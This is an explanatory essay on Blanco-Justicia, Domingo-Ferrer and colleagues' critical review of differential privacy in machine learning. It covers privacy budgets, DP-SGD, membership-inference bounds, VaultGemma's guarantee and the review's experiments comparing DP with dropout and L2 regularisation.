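# Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' critical review of differential privacy in machine learning

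## The review and the concepts it uses

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the probabilities of a procedure's outputs. Cryptographers introduced it in 2006 for statistical queries on databases, and many researchers now treat it as the gold standard of privacy protection. Apple and Google adopted it to collect usage statistics from phones and browsers, and the US Census Bureau used it to publish the results of the 2020 census. Machine learning researchers use it when training models on personal data, because a trained model can leak details of the records it learned from.

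*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* is a sceptical survey of DP in machine learning. Alberto Blanco-Justicia, the first author, wrote it with David Sánchez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, his colleagues at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Catalonia, and with Krishnamurty Muralidhar of the University of Oklahoma. The sixteen-page paper came out in 2022 and appears in an issue of *ACM Computing Surveys* dated 2023.

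Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that researchers who train models with differential privacy (DP) keep them accurate by relaxing the definition and setting its parameters so loosely that the guarantee no longer protects anyone. The protective value of the added noise is then unknown and has to be measured by attacking the trained model, which they find few published works do. In their experiments, ordinary techniques against overfitting (a model's tendency to fit its training data too closely) protected privacy about as well as DP and reduced accuracy less. They call the use of the DP label in much of this literature "deceptive".

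Domingo-Ferrer holds the UNESCO Chair in Data Privacy and works on statistical disclosure control. This practice, which comes from official statistics and is older than differential privacy, involves altering data until both its usefulness and its measured risk are acceptable. The Institut d'Estudis Catalans' *Projectes de recerca finançats per la Comissió Europea (2000-2009)* lists him as local coordinator of a 2006 European centre of excellence in the field, whose other members were national statistical offices.

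### The definition and its arithmetic

Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D₁ and D₂ be any two data sets that differ in one record. M satisfies pure DP if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. One person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of up to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

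Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, illustrates this. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) use it to introduce their system in *RAPPOR*, the paper behind Google's data collection in the Chrome browser. A pollster asks people whether they belong to the Communist party. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth on tails. On heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. Respondents therefore give the true answer 75% of the time, so a "yes" is three times as likely from a member as from a non-member, and ε is ln 3, about 1.1. The pollster can still estimate the share of members in the population because the size of the distortion is known.

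For numerical queries the protection comes from noise, and the amount depends on the query's sensitivity: the most that its answer can change when one record changes. Take 1,000 people aged between 0 and 100. Changing one record moves their average age by at most 0.1, while a query for one named person's age can move by the full 100. At the same ε the second query needs a thousand times as much noise. (Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list the median with the mean as an insensitive query. In the worst case, which is the case that counts here, it isn't: with 500 zeros and 501 hundreds, a single change moves the median from 100 to 0.)

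Under a rule called sequential composition, two outputs about the same people with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined budget of ε₁ + ε₂. Repeating the Communist survey a hundred times with fresh coins brings the total to about 110, which leaves respondents unprotected. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that someone who answered "yes" 75 times out of 100 is a non-member with probability 1.39 × 10⁻²⁴. An analyst who wants m answers within a fixed total ε must give each one a budget of ε/m, and so add m times as much noise to each. The total stays at ε only when the outputs come from disjoint and independent data sets.

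Most machine learning uses a relaxed definition, (ε, δ)-DP, with a small additive slack:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

δ is usually described as the probability that the pure guarantee may fail. It should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that always exposes someone can satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n. Suppose a hospital picks one of its n patient records at random and publishes it in full. Each patient's risk is only 1/n, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes a patient every time. The relaxed definition is attractive because it allows Gaussian noise. Pure DP doesn't allow it at any finite ε, because the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit in the tails of the bell curve.

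### How private training works

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase the error on that example), averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little the other way. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the private version that became standard, DP-SGD. One step goes like this:

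1. Pick each of the N training examples independently with probability q = L/N, which gives a batch of about L examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately and clip it to norm C. With C = 4, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 4 and a gradient of length 3 passes unchanged.
3. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
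4. Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.

Clipping serves the same purpose as a sensitivity calculation for a database query. Nobody can bound a neural network's gradients in advance, so the algorithm limits the norm of each example's gradient to at most C. No single example can then shift the sum of the gradients by more than C, and the noise is proportional to C.

A privacy accountant is a procedure that totals the privacy budget used over the thousands of steps in a training run. It tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with a given record and its probability without it. This loss is random because the noise is random. Most draws of noise reveal little and a rare one reveals a lot, so adding up near-worst cases over thousands of steps badly overstates the total. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant instead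 computes the logarithm of the expected value of exp(λ × loss) for a range of values λ. It adds these logarithms across steps, then converts the sums into the smallest ε they guarantee for the chosen δ.

The moments accountant bounds the privacy loss more tightly than the best earlier theorem, so it gives a much smaller ε for the same noise and the same trained model. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the earlier theorem gives ε = 9.34 after 100 epochs (passes through the data) and 24.22 after 400, while the moments accountant gives 1.26 and 2.55.

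### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. The attack is also well suited to testing DP, because DP should hide whether any one record is present.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined the attack as a game. A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker, who has access to the model, then guesses which it was. A simple strategy is to guess "member" whenever the model's error on the record is unusually low. This strategy works better the more the model has overfitted.

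Blanco-Justicia and colleagues report their experiments in terms of the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If an attacker faces 100 members and 100 non-members, and labels 70 of the members and 40 of the non-members as members, the rates are 0.70 and 0.40, and the advantage is 0.30. Labeling everyone a member would give an advantage of 0, because both rates would be 1. A perfect attack has an advantage of 1.

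### Two traditions of data protection

The review's criticism is easiest to understand in light of its authors' background. National statistical offices have taken a utility-first approach since the 1970s. A statistician chooses a method for altering the data, measures how much analytical value remains and how often an intruder could re-identify a respondent, and adjusts the settings until both figures are acceptable. The privacy claim rests on an ex post assessment, a measurement made on the altered data.

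Computer scientists reversed the order in the late 1990s with the privacy-first approach, in which the data holder first sets a formal privacy condition and then accepts whatever usefulness is left. The first such condition was k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others on the attributes an intruder might know, and so caps the risk of re-identification at 1/k. DP is also a privacy-first approach. Its guarantee is ex ante, meaning that it follows from the design without any test of the output, and it depends far less than k-anonymity on assumptions about what the attacker already knows.

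Blanco-Justicia and colleagues hold that DP in machine learning has slipped from the privacy-first tradition back into the utility-first one. A researcher who tunes ε until the model is accurate enough is putting utility first, as the statistical offices did, but typically doesn't go on to measure the privacy risk as they did, because the DP label seems to make that unnecessary.

Choosing ε with accuracy in mind doesn't invalidate the theorem, and a correctly implemented DP-SGD run with ε = 8 still has an ex ante guarantee at that ε. The criticism therefore depends on how weak that guarantee is.

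### The 2021 viewpoint

Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia, three of the review's four authors, had made a broader version of its argument a year earlier in *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2021), a short opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*. They argued that cryptographers designed DP for interactive queries, where an analyst asks a database statistical questions and gets noisy answers, and that others then applied it to tasks it suits poorly.

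One of those jobs is releasing data. Publishing individual records amounts to answering a query for each person's row. Such queries have very high sensitivity, so a safe ε (at most 1, according to the viewpoint) requires enough noise to ruin the data. This argument is right for records perturbed one at a time, but it is weaker for artificial records generated from noisy counts, because counts have low sensitivity.

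Another is collecting data continuously from users' devices, for which the viewpoint quotes values of ε that people still repeat. Apple reportedly used ε = 6 in macOS, 14 in iOS 10 and 43 in a test version of iOS 11, while Google went up to 9. The Apple numbers come from a September 2017 Wired article in which Frank McSherry, one of DP's inventors, called a budget of 14 per day "relatively pointless". His example was a user with a one-in-a-million medical condition. Since exp(14) is about 1.2 million, a single report can raise the odds that the user has the condition from one in a million to roughly even, and a second day's report can make it nearly certain.

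The viewpoint sets the two companies' figures side by side, although they measure different things. Apple's are daily rates. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, the reverse-engineering study behind the press coverage, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found that each item sent had an ε of 1 or 2, that the total could reach 16 a day across four applications, and that the budget refilled every day. Apple disputed the totals, saying they add up kinds of data it never links. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives ε = 4 for emoji with one report a day, which adds up to 120 over 30 days under sequential composition.

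Google's 8 or 9, by contrast, is a lifetime cap, though an incomplete one. *Differential privacy, part 3*, an analysis by the digital rights organisation Access Now, found permanent budgets of 4.39 or 7.78 in Chrome, but each covered only repeated reports of the same value for the same metric. When a user dismissed an app banner, Chrome reported the site's address under two metrics with separate budgets, so the same visit leaked twice. Domingo-Ferrer and his co-authors call both companies' handling of repeated collection severely flawed, and worse for privacy than the large values of ε. They are right if privacy is measured by ε. Access Now agreed that both systems fell short of DP, but thought they protected privacy well in practice, partly because Apple strips identifiers from the reports and Google's metrics are not very sensitive. These figures are now dated. Apple has since extended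 DP to its generative AI features, and its 2025 statement describing the change gives no ε.

The viewpoint is less reliable on machine learning. In Abadi and colleagues' paper, the moments accountant lowers ε from about 20 to single digits, but the viewpoint attributes the fall to the switch from pure DP to (ε, δ)-DP. Both of the curves that the paper compares already use (ε, δ)-DP, with the same δ. The viewpoint also reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, drops from 86% without privacy to 73% at ε = 8. But Abadi and colleagues retrained only the last layers of the private model, and a model trained the same way without privacy reached about 80%, so DP accounts for roughly half of the drop.

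Its point about federated learning is more convincing. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model by sending a central server their model updates but not their data. The unit of privacy, meaning what DP hides in such a system, may be one record or everything a client holds. If a client's data are a year of readings from one fitness tracker, hiding any single reading hides almost nothing about the wearer. Researchers can instead make the whole client the unit, as the 2022 review acknowledges, but in the usual design the clients must then trust the server to receive their exact updates and add the noise.

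## What a reported privacy budget guarantees

Cynthia Dwork, one of DP's inventors, wrote with colleagues in 2019 that DP without a meaningful implementation "delivers privacy mostly in name". Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that most private machine learning fits this description. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A guarantee means something only if ε is about 1 or less and δ is far below 1/n.
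2. Published work uses ε of roughly 2 to 8 and δ close to 1/n.
3. (ε, δ)-DP and the other relaxed definitions permit extra leakage and shouldn't count as DP.
4. The label "differentially private" therefore promises protection that the methods don't deliver.

This is really two complaints: that the numbers are too large, and that the definition is too weak.

### The budgets in published work

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tabulate the settings of highly cited papers on private training. The table below gives a selection. Its last column shows δ × n, so a value of 1 means δ is 1/n.

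| Training data | n | ε | δ | δ × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 50,000 records | 2, 4, 8 | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 600,000 records | 5.04, 8.19 | 0.000001 | 0.6 |
| Adult (census data on income) | 48,842 records | 0.1, 0.5, 1.01, 2.1 | 0.001 | 49 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 clients | 8 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | 10,000 clients | 8 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
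| CIFAR-10 | 100 clients | 3 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The top row is Abadi and colleagues' experiment, and the last three rows come from federated learning. The claim about ε mostly holds, but Abadi and colleagues also trained a digit classifier at ε = 0.5, and the Adult models use values as low as 0.1.

The claim about δ holds only for training on pooled records. In the federated experiments, δ is at most a tenth of 1/n, where n is the number of clients. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues themselves note that federated learning researchers keep δ well below 1/n.

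Adult is the worst case, with the smallest ε in the table and by far the largest δ relative to 1/n. Its stated parameters would allow a procedure that publishes each person's full record with probability 0.001, as in the hospital example, which would expose about 49 of the 48,842 people. The researchers who trained on Adult added noise instead.

For the other pooled data sets, the dispute is over how far below 1/n δ must be. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, describe a common convention of setting δ to 1/n^c with c greater than 1. The CIFAR-10 setting barely meets this convention, with c of about 1.06, but its δ is still half of 1/n, which is not far below it.

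Loose settings still appear in recent work. *ScoreShield* (2026), on the private release of similarity scores, includes tests with ε = 100 and δ = 0.01 on a database of 22,880 entries, where δ is 229 times 1/n. These settings are at the far end of a parameter sweep that starts at ε = 1, and the tests involve no model training, so they are weak evidence about current practice in training.

### What ε permits under pure DP

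Blanco-Justicia and colleagues use randomised response to show how much protection a given ε provides. A respondent with a yes-or-no secret gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise. This satisfies pure DP with budget ε. At ε = 8, the respondent lies about once in 3,000 answers, and they reasonably describe this as no protection at all.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues then cite a theorem by Yeom and colleagues, who proved that under pure DP the attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1. The advantage can't exceed 1, so Blanco-Justicia and colleagues are wrong to write that it "may be well above 1" for ε above 1. The bound stops being informative once ε passes ln 2, or 0.69, but that is not evidence that protection is missing. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) adds that the theorem doesn't cover (ε, δ)-DP, the kind that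 nearly all the surveyed models use.

Better bounds were already available. *That which we call private* (2019) lowered the ceiling to about 1 − e^−ε, and Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, lowered it again to

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The proof is short. Write TPR and FPR for the attack's true and false positive rates. DP implies two inequalities:

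(1 − TPR) + e^ε × FPR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε × (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε)(1 − TPR + FPR) ≥ 2(1 − δ). Since the advantage is TPR − FPR, rearranging gives the bound. With δ = 0 the figures are:

| ε | True answers in randomised response | Yeom and colleagues' bound | Humphries and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.72 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.39 | 0.76 |
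| 8 | 99.97% | 2,980 | 0.9993 |

No tighter bound is possible for pure DP, because randomised response reaches this one. An observer who believes each answer has a true positive rate of p and a false positive rate of 1 − p, and the difference is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). So for pure DP, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues are right about ε = 8, even though the theorem they cite doesn't show it.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues have less support for treating ε = 1 as a boundary. They take it from Dwork, who suggested values such as 0.01 or 0.1 and, in some cases, ln 2 or ln 3. The guarantee weakens gradually as ε grows, with no abrupt change at 1. Suppose an attacker initially thinks it 1% likely that someone's record is in a clinic's data. Seeing the output once can raise that probability to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 7% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8. Humphries and colleagues interpret their own curve as showing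 near-complete protection for ε up to 0.1, only intermediate protection around 1, the recommended maximum, and no worst-case guarantee from 10 upwards.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also contrast ε with the k of k-anonymity, which they say is meaningful at every value. But every value of ε also limits the risk, and either limit can be too loose to be useful. With k = 1, for example, re-identification can be certain.

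### What Gaussian noise changes

Almost none of the surveyed models use pure DP, so the table above doesn't describe them. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues assume that the relaxed definition is simply pure DP with a somewhat larger budget. They say that (ε, δ)-DP "amounts to" ε′-DP for some ε′ above ε, where

e^ε′ × P = e^ε × P + δ

and P is the probability of a given set of outputs without the person's record. Solving for the new budget gives ε′ = ln(e^ε + δ/P). As P shrinks towards zero, ε′ grows without limit. Gaussian noise makes some sets of outputs as improbable as one likes, so no finite ε′ will do.

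The relaxed definition is weaker in this respect than Blanco-Justicia and colleagues realise, but for ordinary outputs Gaussian noise protects much better than its ε suggests.

Gomez and colleagues describe this protection with a single number, μ. In the reference test, an attacker sees one draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 if the target's record was absent from the data and on μ if it was present. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling these two cases apart from its output is at least as hard as telling them apart from the draw. In the test, the attacker maximises advantage by guessing "member" whenever the draw is above μ/2.

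According to their conversion table, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 has μ = 1.67. The attacker's guess is then right for 80% of members and wrong for 20% of non-members, an advantage of 0.60. Pure DP has the same maximum advantage at ε = 1.4. In terms of randomised response, the respondent tells the truth 80% of the time, which is close to the 75% in the Communist party survey and well below the 99.97% that pure DP allows at ε = 8.

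The gap is so large because the privacy loss from this mechanism rarely reaches 8. The loss averages μ²/2, or about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 1.67, and it exceeds 8 in roughly 4 runs out of 100,000. In randomised response at ε = 8, by contrast, the loss is almost always 8. The rate of 4 in 100,000 is about four times δ, so Blanco-Justicia and colleagues are right to object when people call δ the probability that the pure guarantee fails.

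DP-SGD takes many noisy steps on random batches, so it isn't a single Gaussian mechanism. Gomez and colleagues therefore checked a published CIFAR-10 run with the same ε and δ, 2,000 steps and a noise multiplier of 9.4. Full accounting gave μ = 1.57, which means that an attacker who accepts false positives on 10% of non-members can correctly identify at most 61% of members. Someone who knew only that ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 would have to allow for more than 99.9%, because another procedure with the same parameters could leak that much. Gomez and colleagues find that μ summarises a training run almost perfectly when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps.

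ε is therefore a poor basis for comparing papers, though the review uses it that way. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The 2020 US census release has μ = 2.70, a weaker guarantee than either.

An average advantage of 0.60 doesn't capture the whole risk, because an attacker may name only the few people for whom the evidence is overwhelming. Pure DP limits this risk by ensuring that the true positive rate never exceeds e^ε times the false positive rate. Gaussian noise sets no limit on the ratio of the two rates. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) tabulates how this ratio rises as the false positive rate falls. At μ = 1, it is 9 when the attacker wrongly identifies one in 100 non-members as members, and 55 when the attacker does so for one in 100,000.

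For μ = 1.67, the same formula gives a ratio of about 78 at one false accusation in 1,000 and about 470 at one in 100,000. In pure DP, those ratios correspond to ε of 4.4 and 6.2. At one in 100,000, the attacker can catch at most 0.5% of members, but if the attacker thought each of those members was 1% likely to be in the data beforehand, that probability can rise to 83%. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) similarly concludes that, without further conditions, (ε, δ)-DP in general doesn't bound the share of "member" guesses that are correct.

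Whether ε = 8 with Gaussian noise is acceptable therefore depends on whose risk counts. It protects a typical person much as a decent coin-flip survey would, but for an unlucky few the protection is nearly as weak as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues say. DP has always appealed to people because it covers everyone, so their complaint has more force than the 0.60 figure alone would lead one to think.

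Kulynych and Honkela propose a conversion that accounts for the rare cases. To match pure DP at budget ε, they set μ to about ε/5, so matching ε = 1 requires a μ of about 0.2. The common setting of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 has μ = 0.27, so at this strict budget the relaxed guarantee is slightly weaker than pure DP with the same ε. They also allow a looser rule, μ of about ε/3, when low-probability events don't matter.

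Whether (ε, δ)-DP and Gaussian DP should be called DP is mostly a question of usage, and common usage differs from that of Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, list both among the definition's many variants.

### One record or one person

All the figures so far apply to a single unit of privacy. In some federated learning methods, that unit is one record, even though all of a client's records describe the client. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' most damaging criticism of the DP label is that such a method "can barely be called DP at all".

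The arithmetic supports Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues. Changing one record can multiply an output's probability by up to e^ε, and each further change can do so again. Pure DP with budget ε per record therefore protects a group of k records with budget kε. If a fitness tracker uploads one reading a day with ε = 0.1, the wearer's budget over a year is 365 × 0.1 = 36.5, even though the budget for each reading looks very safe.

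Related records are a problem even when they belong to different people. Humphries and colleagues consider a model trained on patients from one hospital, with patients of other hospitals as the non-members. The model learns what distinguishes that hospital's patients, which helps an attacker recognise them, and the bound on the attacker's advantage no longer holds. They don't regard this as a fault in DP. DP limits what a person's own record adds to the output, and here much of the information comes from the other patients' records.

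A federated system can avoid the fitness-tracker problem by making the whole client the unit of privacy, as every federated experiment in the review's survey does. The drawback in 2022 was having to trust the server, but Google has since built a system that largely removes that need.

In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how the company now trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Phones encrypt their training data before uploading them. The decryption keys stay inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that even the server's operator can't look into. These environments release the keys only to programs whose code is in a public log, and each phone checks the log before uploading anything. Outsiders can read the code and confirm that it adds the noise. In the earlier system, phone owners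 could not check what ran on the server.

The privacy accounting is by device, so someone with two phones counts as two units. The accounting depends on how many training rounds a device takes part in and on the minimum gap between those rounds. Previously, both depended on when phones happened to be available. The new system collects all the data before training starts, so it can give every device the same number of rounds and space them as widely as possible. Daly and colleagues report better accuracy with smaller privacy budgets as a result. People still have to trust the hardware, which has known weaknesses.

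Ganesh and Charles (2025) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that most work on DP still protects individual examples.

### Reading VaultGemma's budget

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025, shows how much the unit matters. It was then the largest open model trained from scratch with DP. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

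VaultGemma's ε of 2 is twice the maximum that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues recommend. Humphries and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 0.76 on the advantage of an attacker trying to tell whether a particular sequence was in the training data. The real limit is probably much lower because the noise is Gaussian, but calculating it would require the full accounting curve, since VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.61 is well outside the range in which Gomez and colleagues found their shortcut reliable.

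The δ is not small for a data set of this size, even though its absolute value is tiny. The training corpus has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is around 1.4/n, where n is the number of sequences. Setting δ this high relative to 1/n is the habit the review's survey criticises most heavily, apart from using large values of ε, and it is still present in a flagship model.

The guarantee also applies to individual sequences rather than to whole documents or people. The training program packs short documents together and splits long ones, so a text of 10,000 tokens takes up about ten sequences. It also repeats some documents up to seven times and counts each copy separately. For seven identical sequences, the general rule for groups guarantees only ε = 14 and δ of about 0.00002. McSherry dismissed the same ε when Apple used it up in a day.

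Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the launch announcement, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. The guarantee therefore covers a person's phone number that appears on a single web page, but not a rumour about the same person that appears on fifty pages.

Google DeepMind is less careful on its *VaultGemma* page, where it advertises models that are "private by design" and says that VaultGemma "helps ensure privacy compliance", although it gives ε, δ and the word "sequence-level" underneath. Claims like these are one reason why the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) commissioned *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which Near, Darais and colleagues published in final form in March 2025. NIST's announcement gives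 the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. No finite ε above zero supports such a promise, and a sequence-level ε isn't a guarantee about a person. Sinha and McKenna accept that protecting whole users would be better wherever it is clear whose data are whose, but on the open web this is usually unclear.

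## The experiment comparing differential privacy with methods against overfitting

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues measure privacy by attacking models, as they recommend. They train the same models without protection, with ordinary methods against overfitting, and with DP-SGD, and then attack all of them.

The experiment has four settings. In the first, a small network predicts income from the Adult census records. A second network recognizes MNIST's handwritten digits, and a third sorts CIFAR-10's photographs into ten classes. The fourth setting applies transfer learning to CIFAR-10. Most of the network is already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and only the last layers are trained on CIFAR-10.

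The methods against overfitting are dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's connections during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The researchers try three dropout rates, each with and without L2. For DP, they try nine target budgets between 0.1 and 1,000, with δ set to 10⁻⁶. This δ is at most 0.06/n, which is much stricter than in most of the pooled-data work they criticise.

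The attacks are the standard black-box ones in Google's TensorFlow Privacy library, and they use only the model's predictions. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues run every attack on the whole data set, on each class separately, on the correctly classified records and on the misclassified ones. The score is the highest attacker's advantage across all these runs.

Each cell below gives test accuracy, then the attacker's advantage. The anti-overfitting column shows one good setting per row.

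| Setting | No protection | Anti-overfitting | DP, ε = 0.112 | DP, ε = 8 | DP, ε ≈ 483 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.4%, 0.131 | 84.5%, 0.085 | 75.4%, 0.083 | 82.0%, 0.099 | 82.8%, 0.079 |
| MNIST | 98.1%, 0.577 | 98.4%, 0.188 | 85.1%, 0.201 | 91.7%, 0.19 | 93.4%, 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4%, 0.642 | 71.8%, 0.099 | 26.6%, 0.12 | 44.0%, 0.09 | 49.9%, 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 85.2%, 0.467 | 84.3%, 0.132 | 65.4%, 0.112 | 81.7%, 0.128 | 83.8%, 0.128 |

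Both CIFAR-10 rows use 25% dropout with L2. Adult uses 75% dropout alone and MNIST 50% alone. (The review's text credits the MNIST result to 75% dropout, but its figures match the 50% run.)

The accuracy gap between differential privacy (DP) and the anti-overfitting methods is largest on CIFAR-10. Dropout with L2 removes about 85% of the attacker's advantage and makes the model more accurate. DP at ε = 8 lowers the advantage just as much but reduces accuracy by 23 points. In the other tests, DP is less accurate than the anti-overfitting methods by about 7 points on MNIST and by under 3 on Adult and with transfer learning.

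Training with DP is also slow. The CIFAR-10 run at ε = 8 took 64 minutes, compared with a minute and a half without protection. Across the four settings, training with DP took 16 to 48 times as long as training without it, slightly more than the 15 to 40 times given in the review's text. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues attribute the slowdown to per-example clipping, which prevents a graphics processor from handling a whole batch at once.

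### The search for ε = 0.1

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also tested how hard it is to hit a chosen privacy budget ε. The noise needed for a given ε depends on the number of epochs, but a researcher who trains until the model stops improving doesn't know that number beforehand. They aimed for ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and planned for 10 epochs. Training took 72, which brought ε to 0.27. They recalculated the noise for 72 epochs, but training stopped after 12. The sixth attempt gave ε = 0.0999 and a model with 12% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

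Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues compare this search to the trial and error of the statistical offices. The comparison is apt, but the search is worse for privacy than they say, because all six runs used the same data and each one informed the next choice of noise. Under sequential composition, the privacy budgets of the six runs add up to about 0.94.

But the problem is avoidable. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) fix the privacy budget and the noise, calculate how many training steps these allow, and stop training after that many. The review's main runs also have a fixed length of 50 epochs.

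### What the attack scores can show

Some of the scores are above the theoretical limits. At ε = 0.112, Humphries and colleagues' bound limits the advantage to about 0.056, and for Gaussian noise the limit is nearer 0.01, but the four reported scores range from 0.083 to 0.201. The MNIST score exceeds even the looser bound that the review cites, which is about 0.119 at this ε.

The scores also barely change with ε. On CIFAR-10, the noise shrinks by a factor of 60 from the strictest budget to the loosest, while the advantage stays between 0.09 and 0.15, with no trend. On MNIST, the strictest budget has the highest score.

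Chance probably explains much of this, because the score is the maximum over many attempts. With ten classes, there are 13 slices of data and several attacks on each. If someone tests a useless attack on 250 members and 250 non-members and reports the result at the best threshold, luck alone gives an advantage of about 0.08. The highest of 13 such results is typically about 0.12, and most of the CIFAR-10 scores under DP are close to that.

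On MNIST, the private models do better on the test digits than on the training digits (85.1% against 83.9% at ε = 0.112), so the two sets may differ in difficulty. An attack can exploit such a difference even if the model has memorised nothing.

A third possibility is that the true ε was larger than the reported one. The accountant assumes that the training program draws each batch independently at random, but many programs shuffle the data and work through it in fixed batches. Without the privacy gained from random batches, the noise in the strictest MNIST run allows an advantage of up to about 0.23, so a score of 0.201 would be within the bound. But the score doesn't rise as the noise falls, as it should if it reflected real leakage.

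The attacks detect gross overfitting. Without protection, the CIFAR-10 model classifies 98% of its training images correctly but only 67% of the test images, and the attack's advantage is 0.642. Dropout and DP each remove most of that advantage. Scores below roughly 0.15 may be mostly measurement error, though, so the difference between 0.099 for dropout and 0.09 for DP doesn't show which protects better. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues acknowledge that an attack gives only a lower bound on leakage. DP also guarantees an upper bound, however loose. Because dropout has no upper bound, a stronger attack could find much more leakage, which is why later re-evaluations used stronger attacks.

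### A weak private baseline

The accuracy comparison has a different weakness. The review's own survey of earlier work includes a CIFAR-10 network that reached 76.6% accuracy without DP and 66.2% with DP at ε = 7.53. DP therefore lowered its accuracy by about 10 points, less than half the loss in the review's experiment.

At ε ≈ 483, the guarantee is meaningless and the noise is light, yet accuracy is only 49.9%. The model classifies only 51% of its own training images correctly, so it has barely begun to fit the data. Noise may explain some of this, but the settings are probably also a cause. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues clipped all gradients at 2.5 and kept the learning rate from the unprotected runs. De and colleagues warn that defaults from ordinary training can be far from optimal under DP.

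De and colleagues, who work at DeepMind, showed how much the settings matter. They started with plain DP-SGD on a 40-layer network and added one change at a time, always at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Change | Validation accuracy | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DP-SGD | 50.8% | |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | Rescales signals within each image; the usual batch normalisation mixes images, which DP-SGD can't allow |
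| Batches of 4,096 images, up from 256 | 70.0% | Spreads the noise in each step over more images |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | Keeps the network's filters on a common scale |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | Adds variety; averaging the copies' gradients before clipping means that the image still counts once |
| Averaging the parameters over time | 79.7% | Smooths out noise at no privacy cost, because the accountant already treats every intermediate model as public |

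With even larger batches and 32 copies of each image, the network reached 81.4% accuracy on the official test set. They also found that dropout and weight decay (which is closely related to L2 regularization) made private training worse. DP-SGD already keeps a model from fitting its training data closely, so adding these methods only slows learning.

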